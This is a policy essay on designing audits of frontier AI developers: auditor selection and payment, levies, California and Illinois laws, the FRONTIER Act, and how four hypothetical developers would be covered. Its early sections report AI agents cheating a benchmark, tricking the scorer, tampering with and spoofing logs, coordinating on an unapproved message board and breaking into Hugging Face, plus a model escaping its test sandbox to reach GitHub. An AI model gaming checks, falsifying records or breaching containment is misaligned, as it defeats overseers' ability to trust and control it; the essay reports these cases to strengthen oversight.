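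Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in a post with the same title. Within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for the benchmark. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could have seen the break-in from its own records, but the investigators needed OpenAI's records to read the agents' reasoning.

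The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze. An auditor who trusts a company's logs can therefore be misled even if nobody at the company lies. The law should require logs that the models cannot alter, and auditors should compare them with a separate source, such as network records.

OpenAI defined July 7 to 13 as the period in scope. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, readers noted that the investigators also had a fixed list of seven questions and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too. The on-site visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to review more data. One commenter objected that the report wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and decide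 whether to invite anyone next time. Another thought it far better than having only the company's account. Both commenters are right, because the investigation produced real evidence but on terms that OpenAI largely controlled.

The amount of material was also a problem, so the team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One AI analyst did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The investigators found no specific evidence that the analyst did this on purpose, but auditors should still be free to use another company's models and should read a sample of transcripts themselves. In remarks reposted by The Code, a person who appears to be one of the investigators thought the team had worked out the overall story but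 expected such work to get harder.

METR wants developers to log incidents like this systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, tracing the behaviour to how they trained and used the models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this work or at least review it. A statute could turn OpenAI's invitation into a duty by letting the regulator choose the investigators, the period and the questions.

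In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Neither seems to have published any results yet, so the six days at OpenAI remain the better evidence. A longer stay could help a great deal, but even evaluators on site for a year may learn little if they see only what the company chooses. Above all, any agreement should let them examine unreleased models and pick their own questions. It should also let them publish criticism without losing their access.

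### How often to audit and what to publish

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major training runs, releases and incidents. Software would continuously monitor settings that can change overnight, because a new tool or a looser filter can increase risk even if the model itself stays the same.

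Illinois requires only the annual audit. The main events of the July attack took about a week, so an annual auditor might not have examined them for months. ARI would let an incident report or a whistleblower's complaint trigger an extra examination, which is worth adding to any annual audit requirement. A small developer that releases one model a year could combine its annual audit with its pre-release review.

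In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them. But even officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted copy. The regulator should get the full version, because without it the regulator can't easily judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

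METR's report is a useful precedent for the public version. It opened with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. A law could require every lead auditor to sign a similar statement. The public version should also state the level of assurance and list anything the auditor asked to see but couldn't, so that nobody mistakes a three-week test of one model for a finding that the whole company is safe.

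### After a failed audit

Illinois's bill doesn't set out what happens after a bad report. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having a fairly thorough one. The maximum penalty should rise with revenue, or the law should bar further releases until the audit is complete.

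Before an audit report is final, the developer should see a draft and have a chance to correct factual errors, with its reply on the record. The response to a bad result should then depend on what went wrong. If the developer has missed a deadline or lost some records, it could get a fixed time to fix the problem, after which the auditor would recheck only that item. That would spare a small company the cost of a second full audit. If the framework is too weak, the regulator should order a change. If a model has a listed dangerous ability and its safeguards don't work, the developer should stop releasing it or expanding its internal use until it passes a retest.

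A developer fails the audit if it hid a dangerous ability, never looked for it or did nothing about it, but not merely because one was found. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do.

ARI would go further and halt development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. This would protect the public, but a dispute over a minor safeguard could cost a start-up months of sales. A better rule would reserve the automatic halt for listed dangers and give the regulator a deadline for settling the dispute.

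### A lighter check for less capable models

Illinois decides who needs an audit by compute and revenue, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Under a capability law, the depth of the audit could depend on what testing has found:

| Test result | Audit |
|---|---|
| No listed dangerous ability | A short check that the developer ran the tests properly, with a sample rerun |
| A listed ability | AAL-2 every year, and a review after any major change |
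| A listed ability that could cause mass deaths | AAL-2 before wide internal use and every year, adding AAL-3 methods as they become practical |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that "the most advanced" companies might be those that produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. This threshold is relative, so a model could move to a lighter audit just because others had overtaken it. Basing the depth of an audit on listed abilities avoids this.

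A model qualifies for the lightest check based on a test that its developer might have run badly on purpose. Each year, the regulator could pick one in ten of these models at random for a full retest by outsiders, using public money so that a small company doesn't have to pay because its model was picked.

An auditor can also learn more about a small company than a large one from a shallow audit. Brundage and colleagues note that an AAL-1 audit provides little information about a company as a whole unless the company does almost nothing besides developing the audited system. For the invented company with 60 employees and one model, a few weeks of auditing might cover most of what matters. A company with dozens of models and thousands of staff would need a much longer audit to give the public the same confidence, so audits shouldn't all be the same length.

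### Whether audits reward paperwork

Auditors failed to stop huge frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues draw on these cases and acknowledge that financial auditing still tends to focus on procedure and can miss wider problems. An AI developer could likewise hire a department to produce perfect files while its engineers ignored them. Large companies can afford such a department more easily than small ones, so an audit that rewards paperwork would also favour incumbents.

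Illinois's audit is open to this criticism because so much of it concerns policies and internal controls. Computer security offers a better model. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and look for weaknesses that aren't on any checklist. AI auditors could attack safeguards in the same way, rerun tests and follow leads outside the agreed scope. The regulator could then compare the problems auditors found by testing with those they found by reading documents, and stop requiring any document that never helped them find a problem.

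Audits need some records. The investigators at OpenAI could reconstruct the agents' reasoning only because the company had kept transcripts, but they would have reached wrong conclusions if they had believed every transcript. The rules should therefore require a record only if an auditor can check it against other evidence, such as network traffic, a repeated test or a private interview.

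## Selecting and paying auditors without favouring large firms

An auditor with good access and a clear standard may still write a report to please the client. In most industries, the company under audit hires and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire them the next year, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the work. An audit system can also fail because auditors are so few, or charge so much, that only the largest developers get an audit on time. A large developer can keep an auditor on contract all year, while a start-up with one finished model has to wait for one to become available.

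Rules that make auditors more independent can also worsen a shortage of qualified ones. Suppose ten firms know how to test a model for hacking ability, and legislators bar every firm that has worked for any AI developer in the past two years. That might leave only two firms, though both would be very independent.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors who please their clients comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four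 changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closest to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut these false reports by 80%.

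The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but it issued closure warnings or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences.

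Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. The researchers therefore didn't need to find more honest people to get more accurate reports.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, when the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Licensing and rotation therefore do little if the client also picks the next auditor. An AI regulator could treat a suspiciously cheap audit as a warning sign.

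Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but every auditor under the new system started receiving it at the same time. The changes also seem to depend on each other. For example, if nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee and still take a bribe from the plant.

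The researchers roughly estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. Two years was also too short to show whether the staff who repeated the readings would eventually collude with the auditors.

An AI audit is harder to check in this way. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two careful auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate. A regulator could repeat the parts of an audit that have a definite answer, such as a hacking test on a stored version of the model, and base any pay for accuracy on those results. Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but if only three firms can audit a frontier model and one has a conflict of interest, the regulator can only choose between the other two.

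### Credit ratings and the large accounting firms

A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. The first examined one agency's ratings of bundled debts. The team that monitored the ratings afterwards was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. The second study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

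In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front. This makes it harder for a company to pay only for a rating it likes, but the company can still choose the agency.

Having investors pay for credit ratings is a sensible remedy, because they lose money when a rating is wrong. The same approach would work less well for AI audits if customers paid for them. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the developer's ordinary customers may lose nothing, so they have little reason to pay for a thorough audit of that danger.

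In financial auditing, four firms audit nearly all of the largest listed companies. A big firm should be harder for a client to pressure, since it has a reputation to protect and no single client provides much of its income. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but think recent American history shows that even a very concentrated market needs oversight. Concentration also makes it hard to punish an auditor. If a regulator bans one firm, its clients have only three others to choose from, and some of those may already sell them consulting services. The firms know this, so the threat of a ban isn't very convincing.

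After the Enron scandal, Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates complaints and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt that. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards the government would approve. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

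A specialist AI auditor may have only three or four clients, so one developer could easily provide half its income. A new auditor could not meet a rule that limits each client to a quarter of its income, because its first client provides all of it. Paying auditors from a common fund avoids dependence on one developer without shutting out new auditors.

### Who chooses and who pays

Drafters have five main options, and each has something to recommend it.

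| Arrangement | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | Quick to set up, and the client can find an auditor who knows its technology | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| The client pays, but the regulator assigns the auditor | Ends shopping for a lenient auditor, with little public money | A small developer still pays the full bill |
| A levy scaled to revenue pays, and the regulator assigns | The auditor owes the client nothing, and small developers can afford it | Someone has to define revenue and collect the money |
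| A public tester | Has no clients, and can use classified information | Depends on politicians for its budget and independence |
| An industry-funded body under government supervision | Can afford scarce experts and computing power | The companies that fund it may come to control it |

Recent events at CAISI, the federal testing centre, show how politics can disrupt a public tester. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the centre's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, amid infighting over which agencies should lead on AI. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A statute could protect a public tester by giving it a director with a fixed term and its own source of funding, such as a levy.

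To see how a levy would work, imagine a fund that pays for ten audits a year. Two of the developers have $70 billion in revenue each, and auditing their many models costs $11 million apiece. The other eight have $20 million in revenue each, and their audits cost $1 million apiece. The fund needs $30 million, and the ten companies' combined revenue is about $140 billion, so the levy is roughly 0.021% of revenue. (The figures are invented.)

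| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $70 billion |
| Cost of its audit | $1 million | $11 million |
| Share of revenue if it pays for its own audit | 5% | 0.016% |
| Payment under the levy | About $4,300 | About $15 million |

Each large developer pays about $4 million more than its own audit costs. A small developer pays so little that it might ask for an audit before its model is ready, so the fund could set a minimum charge of perhaps $25,000.

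The two large developers provide 99.9% of the fund's money. If contributions were voluntary, either could cripple the fund by threatening to leave. The government should therefore collect the levy like a tax, at a rate that doesn't depend on any audit's result.

Revenue isn't a perfect basis for the charge. A well-funded start-up with no customers would count as small, as it does under California's revenue trigger, while a company that makes most of its money from advertising would pay a charge on revenue unrelated to AI. The fund could instead charge each developer on its AI revenue or its AI spending, whichever is higher.

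The fund's administrators also need to know which developers exist. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model was, what data they had used, how they had tested it and what risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so foreign developers would have to register to sell to them. A regulator could use the same register to collect the levy and assign auditors.

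### The board of an industry-funded regulator

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. He wanted its board to include leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power for tests. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security risks, and encourage outside auditors to help with assessments.

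Many of the people such a body would regulate liked the idea. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and that Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Bloomberg, the Trump administration was considering such a body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

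FINRA has a mixed record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, but if FINRA meant to use the label, it is hard to explain why no firm received it.

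Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, understood why the scheme would start as voluntary but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

Hassabis's board would be better than one made up only of the leading developers, but he doesn't say how many seats each group would get or who would appoint the members. Two open-source representatives on a board of fifteen could object to a test that shut out open models, but they couldn't stop it. A statute should give a majority of seats to people with no financial tie to any developer, and have the government appoint them. It should also set the companies' contributions, for the same reason as the levy.

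### Competing private regulators

Some scholars prefer several private regulators to one. Hadfield favours "regulatory markets", in which private companies invest in better ways of regulating AI and sell them as a service. For example, a government might set the results it wants, license several companies to achieve them, and let developers choose among those companies.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. A developer that opted in would have to meet a higher standard of care than usual. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

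Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a single regulator might use a faulty test for years. Competing regulators trying different methods would probably find the faults sooner. A small developer with an unusual product could also go to another regulator if the first one's procedures were designed only for companies that work like OpenAI.

Developers may pick the most lenient regulator. Suppose failing an assessment costs a developer $12 million in delays, and a strict regulator would fail its model half the time while a lenient one would fail it a tenth of the time. The expected cost of delay is $6 million with the strict regulator and $1.2 million with the lenient one, so the lenient regulator could charge up to $4.8 million more and still win the client. Protection from lawsuits makes an easily obtained certificate even more valuable.

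Ball recognised the danger of a race to the bottom and included safeguards against it. Some evidence also suggests that the race isn't inevitable. In related work on Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but reputation clearly didn't keep most auditors in that market honest.

The government could test a random sample of the models each private regulator had approved, publish the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that repeatedly approved dangerous models. Developers approved by that regulator could have 90 days to find another before they lost their legal protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid regulators with bad records.

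A better arrangement would have private regulators compete for the government's approval instead of the developers' business. Regulators could still use different methods and set up new services, but an official would assign their clients. Those whose findings held up when someone repeated the tests would get more clients. Developers could no longer choose their regulator, so they would need a way to object if the assigned one didn't understand their technology.

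### What California set up in September 2026

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One was originally close to Ball's plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

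GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the California bill, which creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending or removing one. Developers who choose to hire an IVO can select it themselves and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the audit's result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a court can consider that a developer had an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

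The second law regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This rule would probably cover voluntary audits of the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Registered auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who had significant responsibility for the audited work while at the client in the previous 12 months. In their reports, auditors must list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access.

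Gujarat's experience suggests that these rules are useful but leave the main conflict in place. A developer can't pay extra for a good result, but it can hire a different auditor next year. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars it only during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start work for the developer days later. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in both directions between auditors and developers.

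AB 1405 could also favour large auditors. Licensed accountants count as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, while other auditors have to meet the new rules directly. Those professional standards also require competence, but they let the big accounting firms enter the market under rules they already know.

The registration fee could matter more. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version costs $5 million a year and 20 auditors share that equally, each will pay $250,000, which could keep out a specialist with five employees. The law limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require every auditor to pay the same, so the agency could charge small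 auditors less.

Neither law requires an audit. MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who called the laws a first step towards audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If California adds such a requirement, it should decide at the same time whether developers may still choose their own auditors.

### Getting small developers audited on time

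Suppose four teams are qualified to audit frontier models and each audit takes three months. Together they can do 16 audits a year. If 20 developers need one, at least four will wait until the following year. If auditors can sell priority, those four will probably be small developers. Even without priority fees, one large company that has six models audited separately would use more than a third of the year's capacity.

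The regulator could put all developers in a single queue, ordered by when they complete their applications, and ban payments for priority. Every developer should get its first audit before any gets a second, except when an incident or a grave danger makes an audit urgent. The regulator should also publish waiting times by company size so that small developers can show if they are waiting longer.

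Audits in the queue need a deadline, perhaps 60 days for a limited audit of one model. If an auditor misses it, the regulator should find a replacement at no extra cost to the developer. Passing a model automatically would be too risky if testers had already found a listed dangerous ability, but the regulator could allow a limited release of other models while they wait for an audit. Any days the developer is late in handing over its records should not count towards the deadline.

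States can save auditing capacity by accepting each other's audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports written for similar requirements elsewhere if they meet California's own. A large developer with an Illinois audit might then need only a short supplement for California. Recognition should depend on what the auditor did, including which model version it examined, which tests it ran and how much access it had. Otherwise developers could get their audits in the most lenient state and use them everywhere else.

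Earlier drafts of AB 1405 restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information, but the final text has no general rule of this kind. The agency could add one by regulation. The law should also require auditors that leak secrets to compensate the developer, because a small developer's one good idea may be most of what it owns.

An auditor that owns shares in a developer's competitor has a reason to delay or fail that developer's model. AB 1405 bars auditors from working where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to affect their objectivity, which probably covers this case. A statute should still name this conflict explicitly, and cover consulting contracts and free computing credits as well as shares.

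AB 1405 gives auditors notice and a chance to object before the state removes them from the register, but it has no procedure for a developer that disagrees with an audit. An AI law could let the developer request a second audit, with the regulator choosing the auditor and seeing both reports. If the developer could choose the second auditor and keep the first report private, it could use the appeal to find a more lenient auditor.

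### Proving that an auditor can do the work

An incompetent auditor can cause harm as well as fail to detect it. The attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI models taking hacking tests broke into real companies' systems, sometimes because people had set up the tests incorrectly. Kahn describes another containment failure, in which an OpenAI model under internal testing spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its closed environment so that it could post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Anyone who tests a model for hacking ability with its safeguards off must be able to keep it away from the internet, monitor it and stop it quickly.

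A regulator can't tell from qualifications alone whether an applicant can audit well. It could set a practical exam using a model with a hidden dangerous ability, a set of test logs with planted errors, and a test environment with a deliberate gap in its defences. An applicant that missed the gap shouldn't be allowed to test a frontier model on its own. The regulator could later plant similar problems in real audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this approach, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

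High standards will shrink the supply of auditors if every firm has to be good at everything. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate, with separate endorsements for specialities, and would let auditors form teams or hire subcontractors. A small biology laboratory could then test whether a model helps with pathogens while another firm examines the developer's computer security. The regulator could also provide a secure test environment for small auditors to rent instead of building their own.

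Auditors also need legal protection to do their jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith testing and audits, provided the auditor follows established best practices. That condition is important after the break-ins of 2026. The law should give some protection to an auditor who isolates a model properly and reports an accident at once, but not to one who leaves the model connected to the internet.

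The number of audits a law requires should grow with the number of qualified auditors. A regulator could start by requiring audits of models that have a listed dangerous ability, whatever the size of their developers, and add routine audits of other models as more auditors pass the exam. If it required all these audits from the start, the largest developers might hire most of the qualified auditors before anyone else could.

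## Applying current proposals to four developers

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring audits of frontier AI, but Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Anthropic has since drafted a rival proposal. This section applies both proposals, and the rules already in force, to four hypothetical developers to show which developers each would cover.

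### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, then adds two higher tiers based on company size. Developers in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
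| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Register, follow a published safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

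The revenue figures are three-year totals, so about $17 million a year is enough for the large tier, and a company's tier depends mostly on its spending. But a company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* mentions SSI (Safe Superintelligence), a start-up worth $32 billion. A company with that valuation and no customers would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent on research.

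The yearly audit checks compliance, while the IVO judges whether mitigation is adequate, which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO, a private firm, would therefore have to weigh, for example, the value of a better coding assistant against a small chance of mass death. The government would approve each IVO's methods in advance, but the bill gives no figure for how much risk is too much. ARI's blueprint leaves that judgement to the government.

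A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition uses the no-AI baseline suggested earlier, since it excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model.

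The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where officials would have to justify the order. A court could review the provisional order before a final order only if the developer raised a constitutional claim. A start-up with one model might lose six weeks of sales before a judge heard its case. ARI would give officials only 72 hours before they had to go to court.

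However, this procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat the June 2026 order against Anthropic for that reason, they would have to put the evidence in writing, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. Because the official could only raise the thresholds, they could exclude more models and developers but could not add any that present catastrophic risk but fall below the thresholds.

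In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In November, the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She published an outline on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the text. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January has to start again in the next Congress.

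### Anthropic's draft and other federal plans

Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers a draft bill. Under the draft, according to an October 16 Reuters story on CNA that relied on Politico's reporting, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft's 50-person and $1 billion figures match those in the FRONTIER Act.

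This seems narrower than what Anthropic asked for in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described a power to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the harm was not imminent. Anthropic has an interest in the change because it lost 19 days of sales to an order that no judge had approved, but the same protection would help a start-up at least as much.

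Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the bill an early draft and infers its likely scope from Anthropic's June proposals. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The alternative spending test improves on the FRONTIER Act because it would cover a rich company with no customers. The framework also accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a capability threshold may make sense.

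The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft's most disputed feature was a three-year override of state law, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July bill's override has no end date. The draft also gave IVOs a wider role. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, every large frontier developer would have needed one to check both compliance and adequacy. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have licensed them. The July bill reserves IVOs for the top tier, which conserves scarce auditors but leaves nobody outside a middle-sized developer to judge whether its framework is strong enough.

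Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another bill, H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have applied to that attack, which began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

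President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It might improve the signatories' practices, but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't apply to companies that haven't signed.

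### The four developers

A is a leading American company, and B is a small one that trains efficiently. C is a huge company whose AI is well behind, and D is a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights. The table assumes that each developer's revenue and spending stayed the same over the past three years, and that all four offer their models in California and the EU. Hassabis didn't set a score for his benchmark rule, so the table also assumes that a model counts if it beats the best score from twelve months earlier.

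| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $60 billion | $20 million | $100 billion | $200 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $30 billion | $300 million | $12 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Training operations | Over 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Distance behind the best model | None | 3 months | 18 months | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | Heavier duties | Not covered | Heavier duties | Lighter duties |
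| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Not covered | Very large tier | Large tier |
| Anthropic's plan | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered unless it rebuts the presumption | Covered |
| Hassabis's benchmark rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's plan all cover C but not B, while the benchmark rule does the reverse. In December 2026, B's model is about as good as the best model of September 2026, and C's is about as good as the best model of June 2025, so few people would regulate C first if safety were the only concern. The biology trial described earlier used models of about C's standard and found no clear benefit to novices, although it was too small to prove the models harmless.

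There are reasons to cover C anyway. It spends $4 billion a year on AI and could catch up in a single release. It probably has far more customers than B, so a flaw in its model would affect more people. And as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued, some risks come from how a company behaves. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends its tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) by saying that not every developer needs the same regulation. These reasons support monitoring C, but not exempting B.

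Because its threshold is relative, the benchmark rule would exempt C's model even if testers found that it could help build a weapon.

The EU covers B only because its compute threshold is ten times lower than the American one. If B had trained an equally good model with 9 × 10^24 operations, the presumption wouldn't apply, and the European Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

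D is covered by some size rules and not others. Its $1.5 billion in spending over three years puts it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but Anthropic's plan sets a threshold of $1 billion in a single year, and D averages $500 million. D's spending would have to have roughly tripled each year to pass that threshold, since doubling would have brought it to only about $860 million in the latest year. Anthropic's plan would thus regulate Anthropic and exempt an open-weight rival four months behind the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge that regulation is a moat for incumbents.

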